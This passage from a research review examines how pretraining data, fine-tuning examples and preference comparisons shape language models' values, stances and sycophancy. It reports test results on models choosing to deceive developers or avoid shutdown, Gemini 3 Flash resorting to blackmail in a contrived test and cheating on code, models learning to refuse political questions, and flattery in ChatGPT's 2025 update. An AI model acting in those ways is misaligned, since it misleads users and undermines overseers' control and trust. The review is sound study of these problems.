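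At 0.36 bit per label, the maths program contains as much information as roughly 12,000 human comparisons. InstructGPT's rankings could have contained at most 76 kilobytes, and the best instruction-following programs are about 16 times that size. Unless much shorter programs exist, labels alone couldn't supply that much information, and most of it would have to come from the text of the example answers or the compared answers.

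Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after their developers' post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. Post-training had made an ability that was already within reach much easier to use. Part of the reduction in program length may simply be due to the developers including training data for both benchmarks in post-training.

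None of the tasks tested values, and the measure doesn't distinguish between knowing a preference and having it. The result depends on the score the researcher chooses. A short prompt asking for kindness would probably do well on a score that rewarded kind answers, and a short prompt asking for cruelty might do just as well on one that rewarded cruel answers. A low number of bits would therefore show that a preference is easy to install in the pretrained model, but not that the model already leans towards it.

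### Changing the pretraining text

To test whether pretraining affects the finished assistant's dispositions, researchers have to change the pretraining text and keep all later training the same. Few have done this because pretraining is so expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI given to models with 6.9 billion parameters, whose pretraining also included 550 billion tokens of ordinary text.

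They produced four versions. They trained the first on the unchanged text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as sinister, using a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one set and badly in the other.

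The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One was misaligned: it served an AI's own power or survival, for example by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions, and the remaining 1,503 tested whether the effects generalised. The percentages show how often each base model, told that it was an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action.

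| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

For a base model, these figures still partly measure knowledge, since a model that has read thousands of stories about honest AI systems will predict that the next one is honest too. The model's behavior after post-training is better evidence of a disposition. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and then used DPO on the same 270,000 comparisons. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged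 pretraining text.

The gap between those two models was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after it, or about 2.1 and 1.7 in log-odds. Most of the difference remained, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the second test used a different prompt.

After post-training, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When they added such stories only towards the end of base model training, the harmful effect persisted after post-training. A base model's leaning therefore does not always predict the assistant's, even when post-training is identical.

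Timing mattered less for the stories of good behaviour. Models trained on them throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models trained on them only in a final stage of a billion tokens. The synthetic documents made up half of that stage. Such concentrated training on chosen material is much like fine-tuning, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining in this experiment may not require pretraining.

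The experiment also put post-training at a disadvantage, because the safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Comparisons aimed at those behaviours might have closed the gap. The researchers also trained each version only once, didn't use reinforcement learning, and measured choices between two written options rather than actions.

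### Trade-offs that follow the starting model

Murthy and colleagues tracked their eight combinations of starting model, feedback dataset and algorithm throughout preference optimisation, which shows more directly how the comparisons and the starting model each affect the result. With either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen gave more weight than Llama to being informative, while Llama gave more weight to how the speaker would come across.

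The comparisons did change the models' preferences, in the expected direction. Models gave more weight to being informative after training on UltraFeedback, whose creators emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. They gave more weight to kindness after training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. After that, the feedback kept the weight each model gave these values somewhat higher or lower, but Qwen and Llama did not converge.

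The estimate of whether a speaker wants to seem informative or kind behaved differently from the others. On its scale, 1 is entirely informative. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama was noticeably lower, but all four PPO models ended up at about 0.7. Those four shared a reward model, which may have overridden the difference between Qwen and Llama. Training lasted only one pass over the data, so it is unclear whether longer training would have overridden the differences in the other estimates too.

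Since both starting models had already had instruction tuning, the differences that lasted may not all come from pretraining.

### Assistants in the pretraining data

Even a preference that comes from pretraining may have originated in an earlier model's post-training. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted enormous numbers of AI-written answers online, and developers collect web text to train their next models. A base model can learn from these answers how an assistant hedges, apologises and refuses. The human comparisons that shaped the earlier assistant then influence the new one, even though they are not in its feedback data.

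Tice and colleagues deliberately pretrained a model on text written by other models. Six post-trained models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote nearly 15 million synthetic documents. The researchers specified whether the AI in each story behaved well or badly, but the writing models supplied its reasons, and their own developers' training had shaped what they presented as good reasons. Replacing the text changed the assistant, so the preference entered this model during pretraining, but it came partly from the post-training of the six writers.

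The blocklist doesn't solve the problem either. It removed text about AI, so it would miss a chatbot answer that someone copied into a gardening forum.

This also complicates claims that ICM works without human supervision. Wen and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that test answers had leaked into pretraining, such as the near-chance performance of Llama models when asked directly. But Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained network could have learned what "helpful, harmless, and honest" means from thousands of conversations with earlier assistants, without seeing a test question. Running ICM on a model trained only on text from before late 2022 would show how much ICM could recover from ordinary human writing. The model would need to be about as capable as the newer ones for the test to be informative, because ICM works less well on weaker models.

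## Do example answers or comparisons set a model's expressed values?

A base model can answer a question about immigration in many voices, and post-training makes its answers more consistent. To find out which stage of post-training does this, Bhatia and colleagues measured stances at regular intervals during training. They started from two pretrained Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two pretrained Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. Their 550 questions came from people's conversations in the PRISM dataset and covered topics such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. GPT-4o labelled the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of them, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

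For each stage of training, they report how much the average probability of a stance changed and how soon it neared its highest or lowest point. A change of 0.38 means 38 percentage points.

### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

The researchers fine-tuned each model on either WildChat, a public dataset of about 256,000 conversations, or Alpaca, a public dataset of about 47,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral answers by 0.38. Most of that change came within the first 9% of training, which is still about 69,000 conversations because training made three passes through the data. Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutral answers and raised its supportive ones by 0.15.

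The creators of WildChat and Alpaca wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models' stances also moved towards those in the examples. Of the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of the neutrality that models learned from WildChat was probably a habit of declining to answer.

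### Ordinary comparisons

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin.

They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal. For UltraFeedback, the changes they list on abortion, immigration and climate change range from 0 to 0.27. DPO changed no stance on these topics by more than 0.13, but PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27. These shifts are smaller than WildChat's effect on immigration but larger than Alpaca's, so "minimal" understates them.

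The researchers attribute the small changes to the chosen and rejected answers taking similar stances and differing mainly in style. Style might also explain the larger changes. When SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, neutral answers fell by 0.24 and opposing ones by only 0.03. If the comparisons reward direct answers over refusals, a model that used to decline the question may start answering it, and its usual answer may be supportive. The measured stance would then change even though the comparisons favoured neither side.

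### Comparisons that differ in stance

To build a synthetic dataset with a clear contrast, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from the two standard datasets and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset always labels the supporting answer as chosen, and the other always labels the opposing answer as chosen. Both versions contain the same text, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the labels.

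The table shows how much the chosen stance rose, averaged over the 11 topics in the paper's appendix. All these models had already been trained on WildChat.

| Model and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supporting | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama, opposing | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, supporting | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, opposing | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

With DPO, the labels could almost completely determine a model's stance. On abortion, Llama's supporting answers rose by 0.84 under one set of labels, and its opposing answers rose by 0.90 under the other. The labels total about 1.2 kilobytes, at one bit each. So example answers don't permanently fix a model's stances.

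The paper's account of DPO is inconsistent in two places. In the main text, support for immigration rises by 0.46 when the chosen answers oppose it. In the appendix, support falls by 0.06 and opposition rises by 0.46, so the main text has the wrong label. Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to the reference model, but the DPO formula and their own description of PPO imply the opposite.

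They also argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards others. This looks wrong for Llama. Its opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have ended at 0.90 or higher, and on average the opposing stance rose more than the supporting one. (Supporting answers may have had less room to rise.) The claim fits Qwen better, since its opposing stance rose about half as much as its supporting one. Both models learned from the same example answers and comparisons, so the difference probably comes from the pretrained models.

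The finding that PPO preserves stances also seems to depend on the example answers. For models that started from Alpaca instead of WildChat, the appendix shows that PPO raised opposition by 0.16 to 0.54 when opposing answers were chosen, and by more than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics. These figures are uncertain because the appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong. If the figures are right for either model, the difference between Alpaca and WildChat may arise because PPO can only reinforce answers the model produces. A model that has learned from WildChat to decline political questions produces few opposing answers to reinforce.

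Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty. But SimPO has no such penalty, and it hardly moved stances either when opposing answers were chosen. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 20 times smaller for both algorithms than for DPO. The researchers took their settings from earlier work on each method, which is reasonable for comparing typical uses, but DPO's larger effect might come from larger updates rather than from its loss function.

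### Evidence from other models

The models in that experiment are small, and its post-training is much simpler than a large developer's. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reported a similar comparison for two commercial models. The researchers took the purely pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

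The two kinds of model behaved very similarly. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran both on 50,000 prompts from real users. They had expected reinforcement learning to matter more. They warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

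The result concerns safety behaviour rather than political stances, and the post attributes that behaviour to pretraining and SFT together. One reader of the post asked how much each contributes, but answering that would require testing the pretrained models alone. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. A developer that relied more on such training might get a different result.

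Studies of OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions, give mixed results on DPO's influence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a standard psychological model of risky choice to the 7-billion-parameter version. When the gambles were described explicitly, the fitted parameters for the instruction-following model were nearly the same before and after DPO. By contrast, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that DPO changed the effects of assigned personas on OLMo 3 about as much as SFT did. Much of that change amplified the existing pattern, making it 1.8 times as strong. DPO can therefore make a tendency much more visible even if an earlier stage determined its direction.

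Political stances may originate earlier, in pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances in training documents with those of the models trained on them. Across eight policy issues the correlation was 0.88, and it was already strong in most of the base models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in OLMo 3's main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data and 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data.

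This makes pretraining a plausible source, but correlation can't identify the source when all the training stages favor similar stances. A model that learned its stances only from the SFT data could show much the same pattern across the eight issues as one that learned them in pretraining.

### Separating pretraining from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues did not study the role of pretraining themselves, but cited an early report of an experiment that did, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The experiment varied the pretraining and gave every model the same SFT. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted an assistant to have. A Qwen model wrote first-person reflections based on it, averaging 53 tokens, and the researchers inserted these into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model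 with 3 billion parameters was pretrained with the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens, another with them only in the final stage, and a third without them.

All the models then learned from the same 300,000 example conversations, whose answers also expressed the constitution's values, but they still ended up with different priorities. In dilemmas where values conflicted, the model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The model without reflections and the one that saw them only at the end favoured learning and creativity. The first model also chose the risky, misaligned option 18 percentage points less often than the model without reflections.

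Raising the share of safety examples in the SFT data from 0% to 60% made the models harder to trick into harmful answers but had little effect on these choices. The researchers also removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model pretrained on reflections still cited those articles, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the model pretrained without reflections never did.

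The example answers still mattered, because they determined whether the values from pretraining appeared in the assistant. The advantage in the dilemmas required both pretraining and SFT, and it disappeared when the researchers kept the SFT prompts but used ordinary answers.

Minder and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that post-training can't install values a model hasn't learned in pretraining, because it included no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. They also trained small models with a single random seed and measured the probabilities of fixed options instead of freely written answers. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage in the dilemmas was only about 2 points. They take this as a sign that the effect grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to be confident of that.

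Example answers may have the most influence on the questions they address, which would reconcile these results with the finding that SFT sets a model's stances. WildChat contains many neutral answers about politics, and models copied them. The dilemmas were unlike anything in Minder and colleagues' SFT data, so pretraining had more influence there. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues traced to pretraining also fit this explanation. A framing effect, for example, shows up only when someone compares answers to two versions of a question, and ordinary example answers rarely demonstrate it. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping by pretrained model in public versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

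### Who wrote the example answers?

Developers now often use example answers from other models instead of hiring people to write them. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, and an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated Alpaca's from 175 human-written seed examples. OpenAI had trained both models with RLHF, so a refusal that its labellers preferred in a comparison could end up as an example answer in another developer's SFT data.

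So when Bhatia and colleagues found that WildChat affected stances more than UltraFeedback did, they were partly comparing the lasting influence of OpenAI's feedback with that of a newer dataset. We don't know how much of GPT-3.5's neutrality came from comparisons, because OpenAI also trained it on example answers and hasn't published the details. But the success of SFT on model-written answers isn't evidence that human comparisons don't matter.

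The same applies to Gemini. If a model that has already had reinforcement learning writes some of the SFT answers, a new model can pick up the effects of that training without any reinforcement learning of its own. Google's researchers say more generally that once a developer has given one model a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models.

### Traits that survive filtering

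Removing the example answers that show an unwanted trait is often a poor way to remove the trait from the model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up by Google DeepMind in June 2026, investigated why, using three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, questioned whether the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

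The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and varied only which model had written the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date remained with answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both largely disappeared with OLMo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Answers by Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave similar results. The distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but depended little on which model had written the answers.

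They then looked for the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce the doubts about 2026, and using OLMo's for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed them. Swapping answers in the same way for the 5% of prompts where an answer involved role-play had the same effects on blackmail. But deleting either group from Gemini's answers had almost no effect.

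Replacing an answer shows the model what to do instead, while deleting it leaves the model to generalise from the remaining examples. Those examples may contain milder versions of the trait or suggest the kind of assistant that would have it, but the researchers couldn't tell which. Blackmail was especially hard to isolate. Blackmail increased when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 prompts involving refusals, less than 1% of the data.

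To study comparisons in isolation, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used a supervised fine-tuning dataset intended to be neutral on values. An AI judge screened 50,000 public examples and removed any relevant to one of 66 values. This filter removes open discussion of those values, but the remaining answers may still pass on tendencies of the models that wrote them, so the experiment may not fully isolate the effect of comparisons.

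### Preferences in lists of numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning, a term Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, show that traits can pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The researcher then trains a second model, the student, only on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes says it loves cats.

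Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. In a simplified version, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ. Its outputs on a given input then change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's change is

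Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the argument no longer applies.

Later work suggests that much of the effect comes from a few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect mostly disappears when researchers exclude the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. The paper also points out that the usual tests don't distinguish between a student that has learned to like owls from an owl-loving teacher and one that has only learned to mention them more.

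Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the models must share their starting weights in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They gave small teacher models a favourite animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than any control, and the median rise in probability among those students.

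| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is usually far weaker. In Pythia, number frequencies carried part of the signal, since random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's kept 40% to 92% of the effect. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while updating all the weights, so it isn't only a by-product of low-rank adaptation, contrary to what the earlier paper's title suggests.

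Google's researchers had ruled out subliminal learning as the cause of Gemini's inherited traits partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. These results weaken that argument, since weak transfer between such models now seems possible. Google's other evidence still counts against subliminal learning as a full explanation, because the student doubted the date less often than its teacher but resorted to blackmail more often.

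Subliminal learning probably explains little of what Llama learned from WildChat, because GPT-3.5 and Llama don't share a base model and the neutral answers are visible in the conversations. It could matter more when a developer trains a new assistant on answers from an earlier assistant built on the same base model, because a reviewer could then read every example without finding the preference the new assistant learns from them.

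## Where does sycophancy come from?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that isn't warranted. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Measurements at every stage of training suggest that human comparisons play a smaller role in sycophancy than the usual explanation implies. That explanation is that people like to hear that they are right, so models trained on their judgments learn to tell them so.

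Sycophancy covers several behaviours, which need different tests. In an opinion test, users describe their background and views and then ask which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the users' views would agree with them about half the time. In a suggestion test, the user adds a wrong guess to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is B". In a pushback test, the model answers correctly and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Sharma and colleagues ran suggestion and pushback tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After pushback, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

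### What base models already do

Early evidence challenged the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from RLHF. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models tended to agree with a user's stated opinion even before RLHF, and that RLHF made little difference. They suggested that models learn this from online conversations between like-minded people. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Google's large PaLM base models also agreed with users, but a blogger who reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy.

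Yao and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A user's suggestion changes the model's answer only if it shifts the log-odds by more than the initial answer's lead. A shift of 2 will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. They tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages and found that post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. An assistant can therefore change fewer answers than its base model even when the user's suggestion shifts the log-odds just as much.

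When the suggestion came with the question, every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons of this kind on four datasets, the base model and the released model trained from it agreed on which suggestion had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this influence has little to do with deference, since merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's claim.

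The results were different when the user objected without naming an alternative. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test in conversation mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had started with the same lead for the correct answer.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more of sycophancy to post-training. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including suggested answers, on five model families. Llama's base model switched from a correct answer to the cued one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the assistant version. These are counts rather than rates, so part of the gap could arise because the base model answered fewer of the original questions correctly. Qwen2.5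 was an exception, as its base model switched 5,580 times and its assistant version about 3,680 times. Its developer had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter and write some of the pretraining data, which might explain the difference, but the experiment couldn't test this.

A base model can also learn some of its sycophancy from data that resembles fine-tuning data, which blurs the boundary between pretraining and post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the model's side of the conversation, then had the user disagree. In most lineages, disagreement made the model more likely to switch its verdict even before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps late in base-model training, when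 the developer added data containing instructions.

Post-training then moved the average effect up or down by only about 11 points in a typical lineage, but it changed which questions a model changed its answer to. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the chance that the model switched rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant, although both come from the same Llama base model.

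### Example answers

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. The table shows how often each model agreed with the user in the opinion test.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
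| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three tests, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. In some cases, that figure understates the importance of the comparisons, because it includes agreement that the base model already showed. In Tülu 3, preference optimisation added 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained since the base model, or 36%. In OLMo 3, the largest increase came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that mainly rewards answers software can check.

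The evidence that sycophancy comes from the example answers used in SFT is stronger for personal advice. On a test of whether models validate users and avoid telling them what to do, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after SFT. Preference optimisation changed the scores by at most 4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data by how strongly each text activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the comparison data had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference optimisation. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. The chosen answers in the comparisons scored higher than the rejected ones, so preference optimisation also pushed in this direction.

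### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. People favoured truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

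Agreeing with the user is not a fault when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore graded both how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They graded answers in HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena (now LMArena).

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
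|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer in an HH-RLHF pair was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time. This supports the direction of the earlier finding, but much of the preference was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement by 14.5 points on valid factual claims but by only 3.4 points on invalid moral ones. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

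Judges may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that shared mistakes make comparisons more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's comparisons fit this conjecture. Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations, but their comparisons don't show the predicted increase in sycophancy.

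### Comparisons that look neutral

Comparisons can make a model more sycophantic even if no judge prefers agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that DPO made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon correct answers under pushback, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. In about half of the DPO data, an answer from Qwen3-32B was always labelled as chosen and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. Almost none of the prompts contained pushback. Chosen and rejected answers agreed with users about equally often, and when only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time.

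The difference came from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including its sycophancy. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

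Yang and colleagues found that DPO had a much smaller effect on the same model, raising the pushback score from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their simulated users escalated from simple objections to arguments with citations. The SFT model already gave way so often under this pressure that DPO may have had less room to raise the score. In both studies, the developer's own DPO stage slightly reduced Tülu 3's sycophancy under pushback.

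An AI judge's instructions are another possible source of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to reward qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with judges told to play down the same qualities. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen qualities raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

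### When optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimising a reward increases agreement with a user's false belief. The rule for the odds between stances applies here, with agreeing and correcting as the two stances. Training to the optimum increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(r(y)/β) is higher over the reference model's agreeing answers than over its correcting ones. (The paper uses the inverse of β.) When β is large, optimisation is weak, and the condition is that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

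The log-odds that people choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one can be averaged over all such pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

Training can turn a mild preference for agreement among human judges into a strong one in the model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and judges choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time. The average log-odds of that choice are log 1.5, or about 0.41, which is also the difference in reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model agrees 39% of the time. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the time.

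Training also doesn't always increase agreement when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 80% of corrections are blunt and lose to agreeing answers 65% of the time, while the other 20% explain the mistake well and win 95% of the time. Agreeing answers win 53% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09. Training then reduces agreement, from 30% to 9% at β = 1, as probability moves to the well-explained corrections.

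Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took many factual questions that came with a user's mistake, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of training therefore depends partly on which prompts a developer uses.

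This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Still, reinforcement learning didn't remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

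### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward appears to have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

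The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, and user ratings score flattery 2 points above a correction. If user ratings get a quarter of the weight and the primary signal gets the rest, the correction earns 0.25 points more. If the weight is split equally, the two signals' scores stay the same but flattery earns 0.5 points more overall.

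In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback when it updated the model. The company's tests didn't measure sycophancy, and it released the update partly because users in a trial liked it, even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The case is good evidence that the choice of rewards can make a model much more sycophantic. It doesn't show how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for each change alone.

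### Where a trait can be fixed and where it began

OpenAI first tried to fix the sycophancy by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced the sycophancy within hours, although OpenAI traced its origin to training. A fix that works at one stage shows that the stage can influence a trait, but the trait may have begun at another stage.

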